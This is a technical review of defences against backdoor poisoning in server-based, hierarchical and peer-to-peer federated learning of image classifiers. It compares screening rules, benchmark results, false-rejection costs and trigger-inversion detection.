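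A second check corrects cases where a node was wrongly trusted or wrongly suspected. The server scores how each node's model relates to the average change in a fixed set of deeper layers, and averages this score over the rounds. It then uses the scores to demote some trusted nodes and clear some suspects. Abacha and colleagues write that honest nodes get high scores, but their published rule clears suspects with low scores. Their code is public, and an implementer should check it before relying on either version.

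The attack success rate never exceeded 2.1% in the main tests, which included Neurotoxin, an attack that hides the backdoor in parameters honest nodes rarely change. Mean clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.65%, compared with 90.05% for plain averaging. Three further attacks targeted particular layers or imitated honest updates. None succeeded more than 2.54% of the time, but one raised the false rejection rate to 16.4%.

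The defence has a fairly sharp limit. Attack success stayed below 1.6% with up to seven of 20 nodes compromised, but rose to 15.32% with eight and 74.94% with nine.

### FedMAST: several signals and a memory

An attacker who knows which property a server checks can train an update to look normal in that respect. FedMAST, the defence from Subramanian and colleagues, relies on the attacker being unable to hide every property at once. It reduces each update to 22 measurements, such as its length, its direction relative to the round's average, and the share of the change in the last layer. Each measurement $x$ becomes

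$$z = \frac{x - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}},$$

where MAD is the median distance from the median across the round.

The server then tests whether an update's measurements are unusual for the round, unusual compared with previously accepted updates, or unusual in pairs. The third test addresses cases where, for instance, an attacker might keep the whole update small but concentrate the change in the late layers. If the two measurements in a pair have $z$ values of 2.5 each, their combined score is $\sqrt{2.5^2 + 2.5^2} \approx 3.5$. The server normally rejects an update that fails at least two of the three tests. In rounds that still look suspicious, it takes the median of each parameter instead of the average.

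A separate test follows each node over time. The change to a layer is a matrix, and its singular values show how the change is divided among independent directions. FedMAST records whether a node's changes are more spread out across these directions than other nodes' changes, and keeps a running score made of 70% of the old score and 30% of the new value. The score stays at 1 for a node that deviates by +1 every time, but settles near ±0.18 for one that alternates between +1 and −1. The server excludes nodes whose scores exceed both 0.5 and the 85th percentile.

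The spectral test was essential against LGA, an attack that aligns each layer's change with the direction of honest changes. It caught 89% of LGA's malicious updates, while none of the other tests caught more than 1.8%. When Subramanian and colleagues removed the spectral test, the attack's success rate rose from 1.18% to 24.14%. Against 3DFed, in which compromised nodes coordinate and use noise and decoy models, the three other tests caught every malicious update and the spectral test caught none.

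The memory takes time to build because the spectral test needs five appearances from a node. With ten of 100 nodes selected per round, that takes 50 rounds on average. The main experiments avoided the problem by starting from a 50-round history without attacks. In one test without such a history, a constrain-and-scale attack reached about 20% in the first two rounds, and FedMAST rejected every malicious update from round three on. The spectral test could not have worked that early, so the result provides little evidence about LGA. On phones that take part only two or three times in all, as in Google's Japanese keyboard model, the spectral test would never start. A node also loses its record if it returns under a new identity, a trick the experiments did not include.

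### FAROS: exaggerating differences in direction

FAROS normalises each update and raises every number in it to a power $\varphi$, keeping the sign. This makes the largest changes dominate the direction. The power depends on how much the updates in the round vary:

$$\varphi = 1 + (\varphi_{\max} - 1)\,e^{-kD},$$

where $D$ is the variance of their cosine distances from the average and $k$ sets how fast the power falls. If the updates vary little, an attacker may be imitating honest nodes, so the server exaggerates small differences more strongly. It then finds a core of updates that agree best with all the others, averages the core, and keeps the $m$ updates closest to that average in direction.

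The differences between honest updates grow too. If the server squares the numbers in the five updates above, without the normalisation, the angle between C and D grows from 52 to 74 degrees, and the careful attacker's update moves closer to A.

Because $m$ is fixed, FAROS excludes the same number of updates in every round, with or without an attacker. Hu and colleagues report no false-rejection rate, which is a serious gap. Several numbers in their text differ from those in their tables. For example, for the version of Wang and colleagues' rare-input attack that keeps the model close to the shared one, the CIFAR-10 figure is 2.67% in the table but 4.67% in the text. The figures below come from the tables.

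| | FedSurrogate | FedMAST | FAROS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes per round | 20 of 20 | 10 of 100 | 20 of 200 |
| Dirichlet parameter | 0.5 | 0.9; 0.3 to 0.7 for LGA | 0.4 |
| Main attacks | Full trigger, distributed trigger, Neurotoxin | Constrain-and-scale, Neurotoxin, BC-Layers, LGA, distributed trigger, 3DFed | Model replacement, constrain-and-scale, rare inputs |
| Attack success | 0.1% to 2.1% | 0.9% to 2.6% | 0.5% to 3.8% |
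| False rejections | 1.1% to 9.1% | 4% to 24%; 24% to 29% at 0.3 to 0.7 | Not reported |

The Dirichlet parameters may be based on different formulas, so the columns don't give a ranking. They do show that defenses with low attack success can treat honest nodes very differently.

### Who pays for false rejections

The server rejected honest updates unevenly. Across Subramanian and colleagues' six main experiments, it rejected 13.5% of honest updates overall, but 69.2% of those from five sets of node data. These five sets supplied 6.5% of the honest updates and accounted for 33.2% of the rejections.

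A node's class counts may not predict whether the server will wrongly reject its updates. In the LGA test with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3, the server rejected five honest nodes 83% of the time, though their mix of classes was about as uneven as that of the other nodes. A defender should therefore log rejections for each node instead of trying to predict them from its class counts.

The loss barely shows in clean accuracy, which went from 95.74% before the attack to 95.26% in the final round of that same test. Suppose that only node D has photographed a kind of sign that makes up 5% of those a fleet of cars encounters, and that accuracy on these signs falls from 90% to 50% because the server keeps rejecting D's updates. Overall accuracy drops by two percentage points, which looks acceptable in exchange for security, but the cars now misread half of the signs of that kind. Something similar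 happened in Wang and colleagues' experiment, when Krum rejected the node that held the WOW planes.

A server can reduce a doubtful node's weight instead of excluding it. FedSurrogate gives rescued nodes a weight of 0.7. In the layers that diverge most, it replaces the parameters of nodes it still classifies as malicious with those of the most similar trusted node, keeps the rest of each update, and gives the result a weight of 0.3. The table shows both treatments for node D with no attacker present, on the assumption that the second number represents a layer FedSurrogate would replace and that C is the donor.

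| Treatment of node D | Second number in the average |
|---|---|
| Full weight | 2.25 |
| Weight of 0.7 | 2.03 |
| Second number copied from C, weight of 0.3 | 1.39 |
| Exclusion | 1.33 |

Replacement recovers almost nothing here, because it overwrites the part of the update that made D unusual. It may still preserve useful changes to other layers. In FedSurrogate's ablation, the rescue step added 1.56 percentage points of accuracy, more than any other component. The drawback of softer weights is that a malicious update also keeps some influence. In Abacha and colleagues' tests on uneven CIFAR-10 data, the average attack success rate was 25.87% under FoolsGold, an older defence that reduces the weight of nodes whose updates look alike.

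The server could instead compare node D only with nodes that have similar data. If another node also saw mostly warning signs and sent (2, 5), neither update would look unusual. But attackers can also send updates that resemble each other, and a small group is easier to take over than a large one. For example, SPMC, a 2025 defence, weights nodes by the coalitions they form with similar nodes, and attacks against it succeeded 79.40% of the time on average in the same CIFAR-10 tests.

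The server can also have nodes train in a way that makes honest updates more alike. In FedDAB, the defence from *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning*, each node adds a penalty that pulls its internal outputs towards those of the shared model and away from those of its own previous model. The server then checks the direction of each update and the signs of its largest 30% of changes over recent rounds. On CIFAR-10, attack success was 1.23 percentage points lower than with the next best defence.

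Each node must run two extra forward passes per image and hold two extra models. By the earlier estimates for a Raspberry Pi 5 and a ResNet-18, this adds about three minutes to a six-minute epoch and uses 90 MB more memory. The penalty may also suppress the unusual knowledge that makes a node like D worth including.

### Dividing the work between edge and cloud

*Edge-Cloud Collaborative Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) starts the defence on the edge node, before the node sends anything. The method relies on the observation that a model learns triggered examples faster than ordinary ones. The node uses the training loss to pick out suspect examples, then trains the model to do worse on them and better on the rest. According to the paper, suspect examples have large losses, which seems to conflict with their being learned faster, so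 reimplementing this step needs care.

This unlearning damages the model, and the node repairs it by self-distillation. The node summarises each layer's output as a map of which image regions matter, then trains successive layers to produce matching maps.

The server then screens updates in two steps. First, it compares each update with the previous round's change to the shared model and drops those that point the opposite way. Node D would pass this test because its update is 65 degrees from a previous change of (4, 1). Next, the server compares the remaining updates with one another and keeps a group containing more than half of them. After averaging, it repairs the shared model by self-distillation on a small clean dataset.

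The results below are for constrain-and-scale on CIFAR-10. The edge rows describe a node's own model and the others the shared model.

| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.56% | 81.85% |
| Edge: unlearning | 2.71% | 50.32% |
| Edge: unlearning and distillation | 5.44% | 81.33% |
| Server: detection | 2.64% | 79.37% |
| Server: detection and distillation | 3.49% | 81.68% |
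| Edge and server together | 3.44% | 80.26% |

Distillation is clearly worth using at the edge, where it restores 31 percentage points of accuracy and only a little of the backdoor. But the full defence is barely better than the server stage alone. That makes sense if the attacker controls a node, because the node can skip the edge stage. The edge stage should help most when an honest node has unknowingly collected poisoned data.

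The full defence also cut the success rate of a clean-label attack, which leaves the labels of the poisoned images correct, from 81.67% to 8.22%, but clean accuracy fell from 88.43% to 75.98%. Yang and colleagues spread the data uniformly over the nodes and give no false-rejection rate, so their results don't show how the defence would treat a node like D. They also claim in the text an attack success rate of 0.08% and accuracy above 90%, which their tables do not support.

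### Where to screen in a hierarchy

In a hierarchy, the edge servers have to do the screening because only they receive individual updates. They may also be better placed to do it, since nodes in one region may well have similar data. If every camera in a mountain district sees mostly warning signs, node D resembles the rest of its group, and an update such as (6, 1) stands out.

Screening at an edge server is weak because the group of nodes is small. Suppose that 10 of 50 nodes (20%) are compromised and that the 50 are divided at random among five edge servers, ten to each. The probability that at least one server has four or more compromised nodes is about 46%, and FedSurrogate began to fail when four in ten nodes were compromised. The probability that at least one server has no honest majority is about 9%. A real attacker may concentrate compromised nodes at one server more than chance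 would, for example by infecting devices from a supplier that serves one region.

The cloud server has the opposite problem. In the crude attack above, an edge server that averaged all five updates would report (4.8, 0.6). An honest region with few warning signs could report the same average, and the cloud server couldn't tell the two apart. Multi-Krum would help little at this level because it needs $n > 2f + 2$, so with five regional averages it can tolerate at most one bad region.

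An edge server could send the cloud server a summary of each update along with the average. FedMAST's 22 measurements and six spectral values come to 28 numbers per update, which is negligible next to a 45 MB model. The cloud server could then compare nodes across regions and keep a car's history as it moves between edge servers. This suggestion is untested, since the experiments with FedSurrogate, FedMAST and FAROS all used a single server. Measurements that refer to the round's average would also need a common reference.

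This screening also depends on honest edge servers. A 2022 review, *Federated learning in cloud-edge collaborative architecture*, warns that edge servers may not be fully trustworthy, and a dishonest one can fabricate both its regional average and the summaries. The cloud server should therefore cap the weight and length of every regional average, even when the edge servers screen their own nodes.

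## Screening neighbours' updates when there is no server

In peer-to-peer training, no node receives all the updates, so each node has to screen its neighbours' models itself. It has fewer models to compare than a server would, and some nodes will have a higher proportion of malicious neighbours than others.

### How many neighbours to have

Suppose that 3 of 20 nodes are compromised and that each node picks its neighbours at random. An honest node with three neighbours has a probability of

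$$\frac{\binom{3}{2}\binom{16}{1}+\binom{3}{3}}{\binom{19}{3}} = \frac{49}{969} \approx 5\%$$

that at least two of them are compromised. That sounds small, but there are 17 honest nodes, so on average 0.86 of them will have a compromised majority. With ten neighbours a compromised majority is impossible, because it would take six compromised nodes and there are only three.

A node with more neighbours needs more bandwidth. The last column below again assumes a 45 MB model and a 10 Mbit/s link for both receiving and sending.

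| Neighbours | At least one compromised | Majority compromised | Exchange time per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 1.8% | 2.4 min |
| 3 | 42% | 5.1% | 3.6 min |
| 5 | 62% | 1.0% | 6 min |
| 10 | 91% | 0% | 12 min |

These volumes are realistic. Biswas and colleagues measured 135 MB sent per node and round for a ResNet-18 with three neighbours.

When each node has ten neighbours, nearly every honest node receives a model directly from an attacker, but honest models always outnumber malicious ones. With three neighbours, most nodes have no compromised neighbour, but a few are unlikely to identify which of their neighbours is compromised. If a node has two neighbours and one is compromised, neither honest nor malicious models form a majority.

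### Attackers in well-connected positions

A real attacker may not pick nodes at random. In *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, Syros, Yar and colleagues trained digit recognisers on 60 nodes with an average of 12 neighbours each. Three compromised nodes (5%) added a trigger to half of their training data and multiplied their updates by ten.

The researchers compared attacks from random nodes with attacks from well-connected ones, chosen for example by PageRank, which scores nodes higher if they are linked to other well-linked nodes. When clean accuracy had reached 90% or 93%, attacks from well-connected nodes were generally about twice as successful. Once it reached 97%, attacks from any position succeeded almost everywhere, so a good position mainly helps the attacker succeed sooner. An attacker who could see only a fifth of the network still reached 98%, compared with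 99% for one who could see all of it.

When lost connections made each node miss updates from some of its neighbours, the backdoor also tended to be stronger early on, at 80% and 90% clean accuracy. The difference disappeared later.

As Syros and colleagues made the class mix more uneven, clean accuracy rose more slowly and the attack became more successful. They attribute this to fewer honest nodes holding enough correctly labelled examples of each class, which lets the enlarged malicious updates overpower the honest ones.

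The network with hubs, a few nodes that have far more links than the rest, was the most vulnerable of the three types compared. It also had more links overall, with 19.2 neighbours per node against 12 and 5.5 in the others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hubs.

### Separate limits for neighbours and for the node itself

In these experiments, norm clipping with one limit for all updates either harmed the model or did little against the attack. A limit of 0.05 stopped the model from learning. A limit of 0.25 cut attack success from 100% to 40% but greatly reduced accuracy, and with a limit of 1 the attack was nearly as successful as without a defence. Trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest value of each parameter before averaging, did not reduce attack success.

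A node's own update is honest at least in the sense that the node did the training itself, so Syros and colleagues give it a looser limit of 1 and limit each neighbour's update to 0.1. If a node averages its own update and those of 12 neighbours with equal weight, one neighbour can move its model by at most 0.1/13, or about 0.008, per round, while the node's own training can move it by up to 0.077. If all 12 neighbours' updates point in the same direction, together they can move the model by up to 0.092, so the node still learns from them.

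In the main test, six well-connected nodes out of 60 were compromised. After 200 rounds, attack success was 0 and clean accuracy was 96%. The defence also brought attack success to about 0 on uneven data with three compromised nodes, although accuracy rose more slowly.

As an exception, the researchers left clipping off for about the first 50 rounds on CIFAR-10, because each node's model starts out moving in its own direction and tight clipping can prevent the models from coming together. They call this period the agreement phase. Clipping then contained the backdoor within 200 rounds, but the attack was mild, with one compromised node out of 30, 0.5% poisoned data and no enlargement of the node's update. They left testing against attackers who know about the defence to future work.

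A later test was much less favourable. Biswas and colleagues used the same limits on 16 nodes with three neighbours each. Two of the 16 nodes were compromised. FEMNIST is a dataset of handwritten characters sorted by writer, and TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes. Each cell gives attack success, then clean accuracy.

| Data | No defence | Two limits | Rejecting exactly the attackers |
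|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Dirichlet 0.5 | 72.4%, 43.2% | 24.9%, 38.4% | 0.1%, 54.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Dirichlet 0.25 | 78.0%, 35.3% | 29.3%, 31.0% | 0.1%, 48.4% |
| FEMNIST | 99.8%, 69.4% | 57.7%, 68.0% | 0.0%, 73.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 46.9%, 28.3% | 9.4%, 20.0% | 0.0%, 48.2% |

Uneven data doesn't fully explain the attack's success, which was still 32.9% when the CIFAR-10 data was split evenly. The limits are a more likely cause, since the right limit depends on the system. They look too loose on FEMNIST, and on TinyImageNet they reduce accuracy a lot. Biswas and colleagues note that the method has no rule for setting them. They also found that any agreement phase on FEMNIST let in the backdoor, which then persisted, so they had to drop the phase there.

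The retest shows that the published limits don't work for other systems, but different limits might. For example, a node could scale both limits to the typical length of its own recent updates, though this would need testing.

### Accepting only models close to the node's own

A node can also reject a neighbour's model outright if it is too far from its own. BALANCE, the method that Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, propose, works this way. After training in round $t$ of $T$, node $i$ accepts neighbour $j$'s model if

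$$\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert \le \gamma\, e^{-\kappa t/T}\, \lVert w_i \rVert .$$

Each node averages the models it accepts and mixes the result with its own model, usually half and half. With the default settings of $\gamma = 0.3$ and $\kappa = 1$, an accepted model may differ from the node's own by up to 30% of the length of the node's model at the start of training, and by up to 11% at the end. The threshold shrinks because honest models should move closer together as training converges.

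For a node whose model is (4, 3), which has a length of 5, the threshold starts at 1.50, falls to 0.91 halfway through training and ends at 0.55. The table assumes that the models do not change during training.

| Neighbour | Model | Distance | Start | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, similar data | (4.3, 3.4) | 0.5 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| D, mostly warning signs | (3.2, 3.6) | 1.0 | Accept | Reject | Reject |
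| E, compromised, crude | (10, −2) | 7.8 | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| E, compromised, careful | (4.4, 2.7) | 0.5 | Accept | Accept | Accept |

The careful attacker is exactly as close as A, so no threshold can separate the two. Rejecting D also helps the attacker. When the node accepts A, D and E, each has a weight of one sixth in the node's new model. If it rejects D, A and E have a weight of one quarter each, and if E were the only neighbour left, its weight would be one half. A safer variant might return the weight of rejected neighbours to the node's own model, but learning would be slower. If the node accepts no neighbours, the published formula divides by zero, so an implementation has to handle that case, most simply by keeping the node's own model.

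BALANCE needs very little computation, because each node computes only one distance per neighbour. It also needs no clean data or extra communication. A node can check each model as it arrives, add it to a running total and delete it.

In published tests with a fifth of the nodes compromised, BALANCE held the highest attack success rate at any honest node to 1% or 2% on four datasets. Three of these tests used 20 nodes with ten neighbours each, and the fourth used 30 nodes with 15 neighbours each. On handwritten digits, the highest clean error was 11% under the backdoor attack, against 10% for plain averaging without an attack. When all nodes trained alone, the worst node had a 29% error, so the nodes gained from cooperating. BALANCE also held attack success to 1% when each node had a 20% chance of being offline in any round.

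The attack was crude, however. Under plain averaging it raised clean error on digits to 90%, the same as a model that gives every input the same answer. A malicious model that does this much damage is probably far from the honest ones. On a dataset of celebrity faces, the attack reached only 1% without any defence, so BALANCE's 2% on that dataset isn't evidence for or against the defence.

Fang and colleagues also prove that training converges despite attackers, provided the honest nodes remain connected once the compromised nodes are removed. For a strongly convex loss, the bound on a node's final loss contains a term proportional to $\gamma(1-a)$, where $a$ is the weight of the node's own model. This term shrinks to zero as $\gamma$ does, so the guarantee is strongest for a node that accepts none of its neighbours' updates. That makes sense under the proof's assumption that all nodes have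 the same kind of data, but it means the theorem can't show what cooperation adds. The theorem also bounds only ordinary loss, which a good backdoor hardly changes.

### A threshold that follows the neighbours

Bouchiha and colleagues propose an adaptive version, ABALANCE. The node computes its distances $d$ to all its neighbours' models and sets the threshold to

$$\tau_t = \frac{\min\bigl(\mathrm{median}(d) + \sigma,\; \tau_{t-1}\bigr)}{1 + \gamma\,\sigma\,\lambda(t)},$$

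where $\sigma$ is the median distance of the values in $d$ from their own median, and $\lambda(t)$ grows during training.

Suppose the nodes start from different random models, so the honest neighbours of the node above are at distances of 1.8, 2.0, 2.4 and 2.6, and a compromised one is at 7.8. With BALANCE's first threshold of 1.50, the node rejects all five models. In ABALANCE, the median is 2.4 and $\sigma$ is 0.4. If $\lambda$ is zero at the start, the threshold is 2.8, so the node accepts the four honest models and rejects the compromised one.

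The median is only as reliable as the neighbours it is computed from. If a node has three neighbours, an honest one at 2.0 and two compromised ones at 5.0 and 5.2, the first threshold is 5.2 and the node accepts all three. BALANCE would have rejected them all. ABALANCE therefore suits a node with ten neighbours much better than one with three.

The threshold can never rise, which stops attackers from loosening it later, but the node may keep rejecting an honest neighbour whose data changes during training. The node also needs every distance before it can accept any model, so it must store the models or read them twice.

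### The BackDFL benchmark

BackDFL, published in August 2026, is the broadest comparison of these defences. In the main tests, Bouchiha and colleagues gave each of 20 nodes ten neighbours and compromised three of the nodes (15%), which poisoned a quarter of their own data. Each node started from a different model, and the attack lasted from round 30 to round 60.

The tests used three attacks. Neurotoxin was also used to test FedSurrogate. The other two, A3FL and IBA, optimise the trigger itself so that it works well and the resulting updates are harder to filter out.

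Eight of the 13 defences come from training with a server: norm clipping, Weak-DP (clipping with added noise), trimmed mean, M-Krum, FLAME, and three other methods that screen updates before averaging (DeepSight, SPP and MMAD). Each node applied these to its neighbours' updates. The other five are for peer-to-peer training. Besides BALANCE and ABALANCE, they are SCCLIP, which clips neighbours' models relative to the node's own; UBAR, which keeps models that are close to the node's own and have a lower loss; and DFL-Dual, which clusters neighbours and rates how far to trust them.

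The table gives the highest attack success rate at any honest node, in percent. The data is uneven except in the last column.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: Neurotoxin | CIFAR-10: A3FL | CIFAR-10: IBA | Signs: Neurotoxin | Signs: A3FL | Signs: IBA | Signs: IBA, even data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | 25.8 | 38.8 | 84.0 | 29.1 | 52.7 | 74.6 | 80.6 |
| Weak-DP | 26.9 | 40.8 | 87.0 | 53.1 | 60.5 | 80.4 | 84.4 |
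| Trimmed mean | 26.1 | 41.7 | 87.0 | 11.5 | 39.0 | 66.4 | 66.7 |
| M-Krum | 20.5 | 77.6 | 79.3 | 77.3 | 85.1 | 84.1 | 4.6 |
| FLAME | 23.9 | 43.6 | 88.2 | 6.4 | 36.4 | 67.9 | 10.0 |
| DeepSight | 22.3 | 38.6 | 78.2 | 27.7 | 77.4 | 55.4 | 49.7 |
| SPP | 42.6 | 68.9 | 93.8 | 6.4 | 4.7 | 39.7 | 29.1 |
| MMAD | 17.8 | 62.5 | 76.9 | 81.0 | 80.1 | 83.3 | 8.3 |
| SCCLIP | 69.4 | 38.8 | 81.0 | 83.2 | 89.8 | 86.6 | 58.8 |
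| UBAR | 22.6 | 81.9 | 80.7 | 7.3 | 26.1 | 40.2 | 4.6 |
| DFL-Dual | 21.3 | 34.3 | 81.7 | 45.6 | 79.8 | 76.5 | 4.4 |
| BALANCE | 55.3 | 50.4 | 85.7 | 51.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 | 46.5 |
| ABALANCE | 48.5 | 48.6 | 91.2 | 9.5 | 7.4 | 37.0 | 8.2 |

IBA beat every defence on CIFAR-10. Its lowest success rate was 76.9% on uneven data and 67.7% on even data, so uneven data isn't the main reason the defences failed. On traffic signs, six defences held IBA's success rate to 10% or less when the data was even. When the data was uneven, only ABALANCE, SPP and UBAR kept it below 50%, although the paper's text leaves out SPP.

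Bouchiha and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 is more vulnerable because its classes lie closer together. That is plausible, but they also used a different kind of model for each dataset, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a small custom network for traffic signs. Another possibility is that a trigger optimised against a model may fool it without any backdoor, as a universal adversarial patch does, and no screening of updates could prevent that. Testing the same trigger on a model trained only by honest nodes would show how much of the 76.9% is due to a planted backdoor, but the benchmark's main table has no such baseline.

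FLAME and ABALANCE had the lowest mean attack success over all attacks and both datasets, at 34.1% and 34.7%. ABALANCE's mean was 12% on traffic signs but 57% on CIFAR-10, where plain norm clipping did better with 46%. The benchmark comes from the people who designed ABALANCE. All three attacks are older than ABALANCE, so nobody has yet shown how well it resists an attacker who targets its threshold.

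Some defences appear to have been worse than none. In a separate test with what seem to be the same settings, A3FL reached a 58.4% success rate against plain averaging on unevenly distributed traffic-sign data. Six of the 13 defences have higher rates in the table, including M-Krum at 85.1% and MMAD at 80.1%. For methods that reject neighbours, the likely reason is that, as in the example above, a node that rejects honest neighbours and keeps a compromised one gives the compromised one more weight.

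Rejecting honest models also lowered accuracy. Under the Neurotoxin attack on uneven traffic-sign data, UBAR held attack success to 7.3%, but clean accuracy at the worst honest node was 79.5%, compared with 92.9% with ABALANCE.

### Results that depend on the settings

The results depended heavily on batch size and the amount of local training. ABALANCE held A3FL's success rate on traffic signs to 7.4% with batches of 32 images, but the rate was 22.9% with batches of 48 and 57.6% with batches of 16, hardly better than the 61.2% without a defence. This matters at the edge because nodes with little memory tend to use small batches. Waykole and Lone's Raspberry Pi, for example, trained on eight images at a time. With FLAME, the attack success rate rose from 10.2% with one local epoch per round to 47.8% with ten.

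The length of the attack may matter as much. In a test of different degrees of uneven data, FLAME and MMAD held A3FL on traffic signs to between 3% and 6%, compared with 36.4% and 80.1% in the main table. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but several of its additional tests used a short attack, in one case six rounds instead of 30, which may be the reason here too. A defender who reads only the shorter tests would greatly overestimate MMAD.

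Weaker defences are sensitive to the weight a node gives its own model. When this weight was lowered from 0.5 to 0.3 in the six-round test, attack success reached 39% to 50% under norm clipping, Weak-DP, SCCLIP and UBAR, but stayed at or below 7% under FLAME and ABALANCE. Raising the weight protects a node from its neighbours but reduces what it learns from them.

The benchmark also includes easier tasks. On handwritten digits, nearly every defence removed A3FL's backdoor at once, and only Weak-DP failed. On FEMNIST, M-Krum, MMAD, BALANCE and ABALANCE blocked the same attack from the first round, but its success rate stayed close to 100% under the clipping methods for all 49 rounds measured. A defence may therefore pass a test on digits only because the test is easy.

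### Why rules that work at a server fail at a node

Bouchiha and colleagues tested the Neurotoxin attack on smartphone movement data with and without a server. With a server, M-Krum, FLAME and SPP kept attack success between 16% and 21%. The data has six classes, so even a clean model could show about 17% attack success if the test includes examples of the target class. When each node instead applied the same rules to its neighbours' updates, attack success reached nearly 100% with SPP, and M-Krum and FLAME no longer removed the attack completely.

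One cause is that a node has too few updates to compare. A server that receives 20 updates can identify which ones differ from the rest, but a node in a ring receives only two, and if they differ, it can't tell from those alone which is unusual. Biswas and colleagues make the same point about Multi-Krum, which has to estimate from those two updates what an outlier looks like. Uneven data adds to the problem, because a few honest models can easily be far apart by chance.

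A node can decide between two neighbours' updates by comparing each with its own model, as BALANCE does. But that model includes updates the node accepted in earlier rounds. If some of those were malicious, the model slowly moves towards the attacker's, and later malicious updates look normal.

In this example, a parameter is 0 in every honest model, and the attacker wants to raise it to 1.0. Each honest node accepts only values within 0.5 of its own, so it would reject 1.0. It has ten neighbours, one of them compromised, and gives each neighbour a weight of 0.05. Each round, the attacker sends a value 0.5 above the honest nodes' current value. This raises their value by 0.025.

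| Round | Honest nodes' value | Highest value they accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

After 20 rounds the value of 1.0 passes the screening, and the honest neighbours' values now agree with it more closely because they have drifted too. The example leaves out the honest nodes' own training, which would pull the value back if their data included examples that contradict the backdoor. If the trigger is rare, their data may contain no such examples. A shrinking threshold slows the drift but doesn't reverse it.

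Biswas and colleagues tested one attacker among 16 nodes, with CIFAR-10 data split unevenly among them. The backdoor first reached the attacker's direct neighbours, where attack success rose above 80%, and then spread to the other nodes. Average attack success still reached 55% when honest nodes rejected half of the malicious updates and 34% when they rejected three quarters, so a screening rule needs to catch more than three quarters of them.

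The backdoor also persists after the attacker leaves. In another run, the attacker stopped after 100 rounds, and attack success fell by only 30 percentage points over the next 80 rounds. Attack success recovered quickly when the attacker returned.

A node could instead compare its neighbours' models with a second model that it trains only on its own data. Neighbours cannot contaminate that model, but it would take another 45 MB and more training time. If data is uneven across nodes, the second model would also differ from honest neighbours' models, so a threshold loose enough to accept them might also accept an attacker's.

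### The effect of network shape

Bouchiha and colleagues repeated the Neurotoxin attack on movement data in six networks. Without a defence, peak attack success at the worst-affected honest node was 65.3% in a network of 50 nodes with ten neighbours each, and 97.8% in a ring. It was about 88% to 95% in three irregular networks, including one with hubs.

The ring's high figure does not necessarily contradict the finding by Syros and colleagues that networks with hubs are the most vulnerable, because they averaged attack success over all participants, while the benchmark reports it for the worst node. In a ring where each node gives half the weight to its own model, a compromised neighbour contributes a quarter of the new model, so the nodes beside an attacker are strongly affected. Nodes on the far side of the ring receive the backdoor only after it has passed through many honest models.

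Slow spreading may also explain why several weak defences recovered in the ring after the attack stopped. Norm clipping brought the backdoor under control after 24 rounds, DeepSight after 22 and SPP after 16. The same defences had not done so after 50 rounds in the irregular networks, or in a 20-node network where each node had seven neighbours. Shorter paths between nodes also spread honest corrections faster, but this helps only defences that keep the backdoor out.

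Only ABALANCE and UBAR suppressed the backdoor in all six networks, within six rounds and with final attack success of 21% or less. Trimmed mean stopped it immediately in five networks, but in the small-world network, where most links are local and a few are shortcuts, attack success ended at 43.9%. This was one of the easiest combinations of task and attack in the benchmark, so the results are closer to a best case than to a forecast of how these defences would perform against IBA on photographs.

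The attackers' positions in the network can matter even under a good defence. Biswas and colleagues placed two attackers side by side in a ring of 16 nodes that used ARGUS, a defence in which neighbours check one another's findings. The two honest nodes next to the pair had an attack success rate of 48.5%, while the other honest nodes averaged 5.7%. If the defender can choose the links, each node should have neighbours from different suppliers and sites, so that one compromised batch of devices is less likely to surround it.

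## Testing a received model with the node's own data

The screening rules described so far compare models with one another, so they work poorly when a node has too few honest models to compare. A node can also test a single model on its own images, whether or not it trusts the sender. This works even with secure aggregation, which doesn't hide the combined model. But detecting a backdoor this way is difficult because the node doesn't know what the trigger looks like.

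### Searching for a trigger

Trigger inversion works backwards from the effect of a backdoor. If a model has learned to answer "speed limit" whenever it sees a yellow square, some small patch will turn almost any sign into a speed limit, and a search may find it. The node takes these steps:

1. It chooses a target class $t$ and takes clean images of the other classes.
2. It creates a random mask $m$ and a random pattern $\delta$. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how strongly the pattern covers the image there.
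3. It adjusts both until the model assigns most of the stamped images to $t$, while keeping the mask as small as possible.
4. It stamps the result on images it didn't use in the search and counts how many the model assigns to $t$.
5. It repeats this for every class and checks whether one class needs a much smaller mask than the rest.

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *FLIP*, write the search in step 3 as minimising

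$$\mathcal{L}\bigl(f(x'),\,t\bigr) + \alpha\,\lVert m\rVert_1, \qquad x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\delta.$$

The first term measures how far the model $f$'s output on the stamped image $x'$ is from $t$, and $\lVert m\rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask's values. A pixel with a brightness of 0.2, stamped with a pattern value of 1.0 and a mask value of 0.75, ends up with a brightness of 0.8. If the weight $\alpha$ is too high, the mask shrinks to nothing and redirects no images. If it is too low, the search can paste a whole speed-limit sign over every image, which would work on any model.

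Suppose a node finds the following masks for a model with ten classes of sign. Each image has 1,024 pixels.

| Target class | Mask size (pixels) | New images redirected, of 20 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 88 | 19 | −0.4 |
| Warning | 95 | 18 | 0.1 |
| Give way | 102 | 19 | 0.7 |
| No entry | 79 | 20 | −1.0 |
| Parking | 110 | 18 | 1.3 |
| Speed limit | 14 | 20 | −5.9 |
| One way | 91 | 19 | −0.1 |
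| Keep right | 84 | 19 | −0.7 |
| Roundabout | 99 | 18 | 0.4 |
| No overtaking | 106 | 19 | 1.0 |

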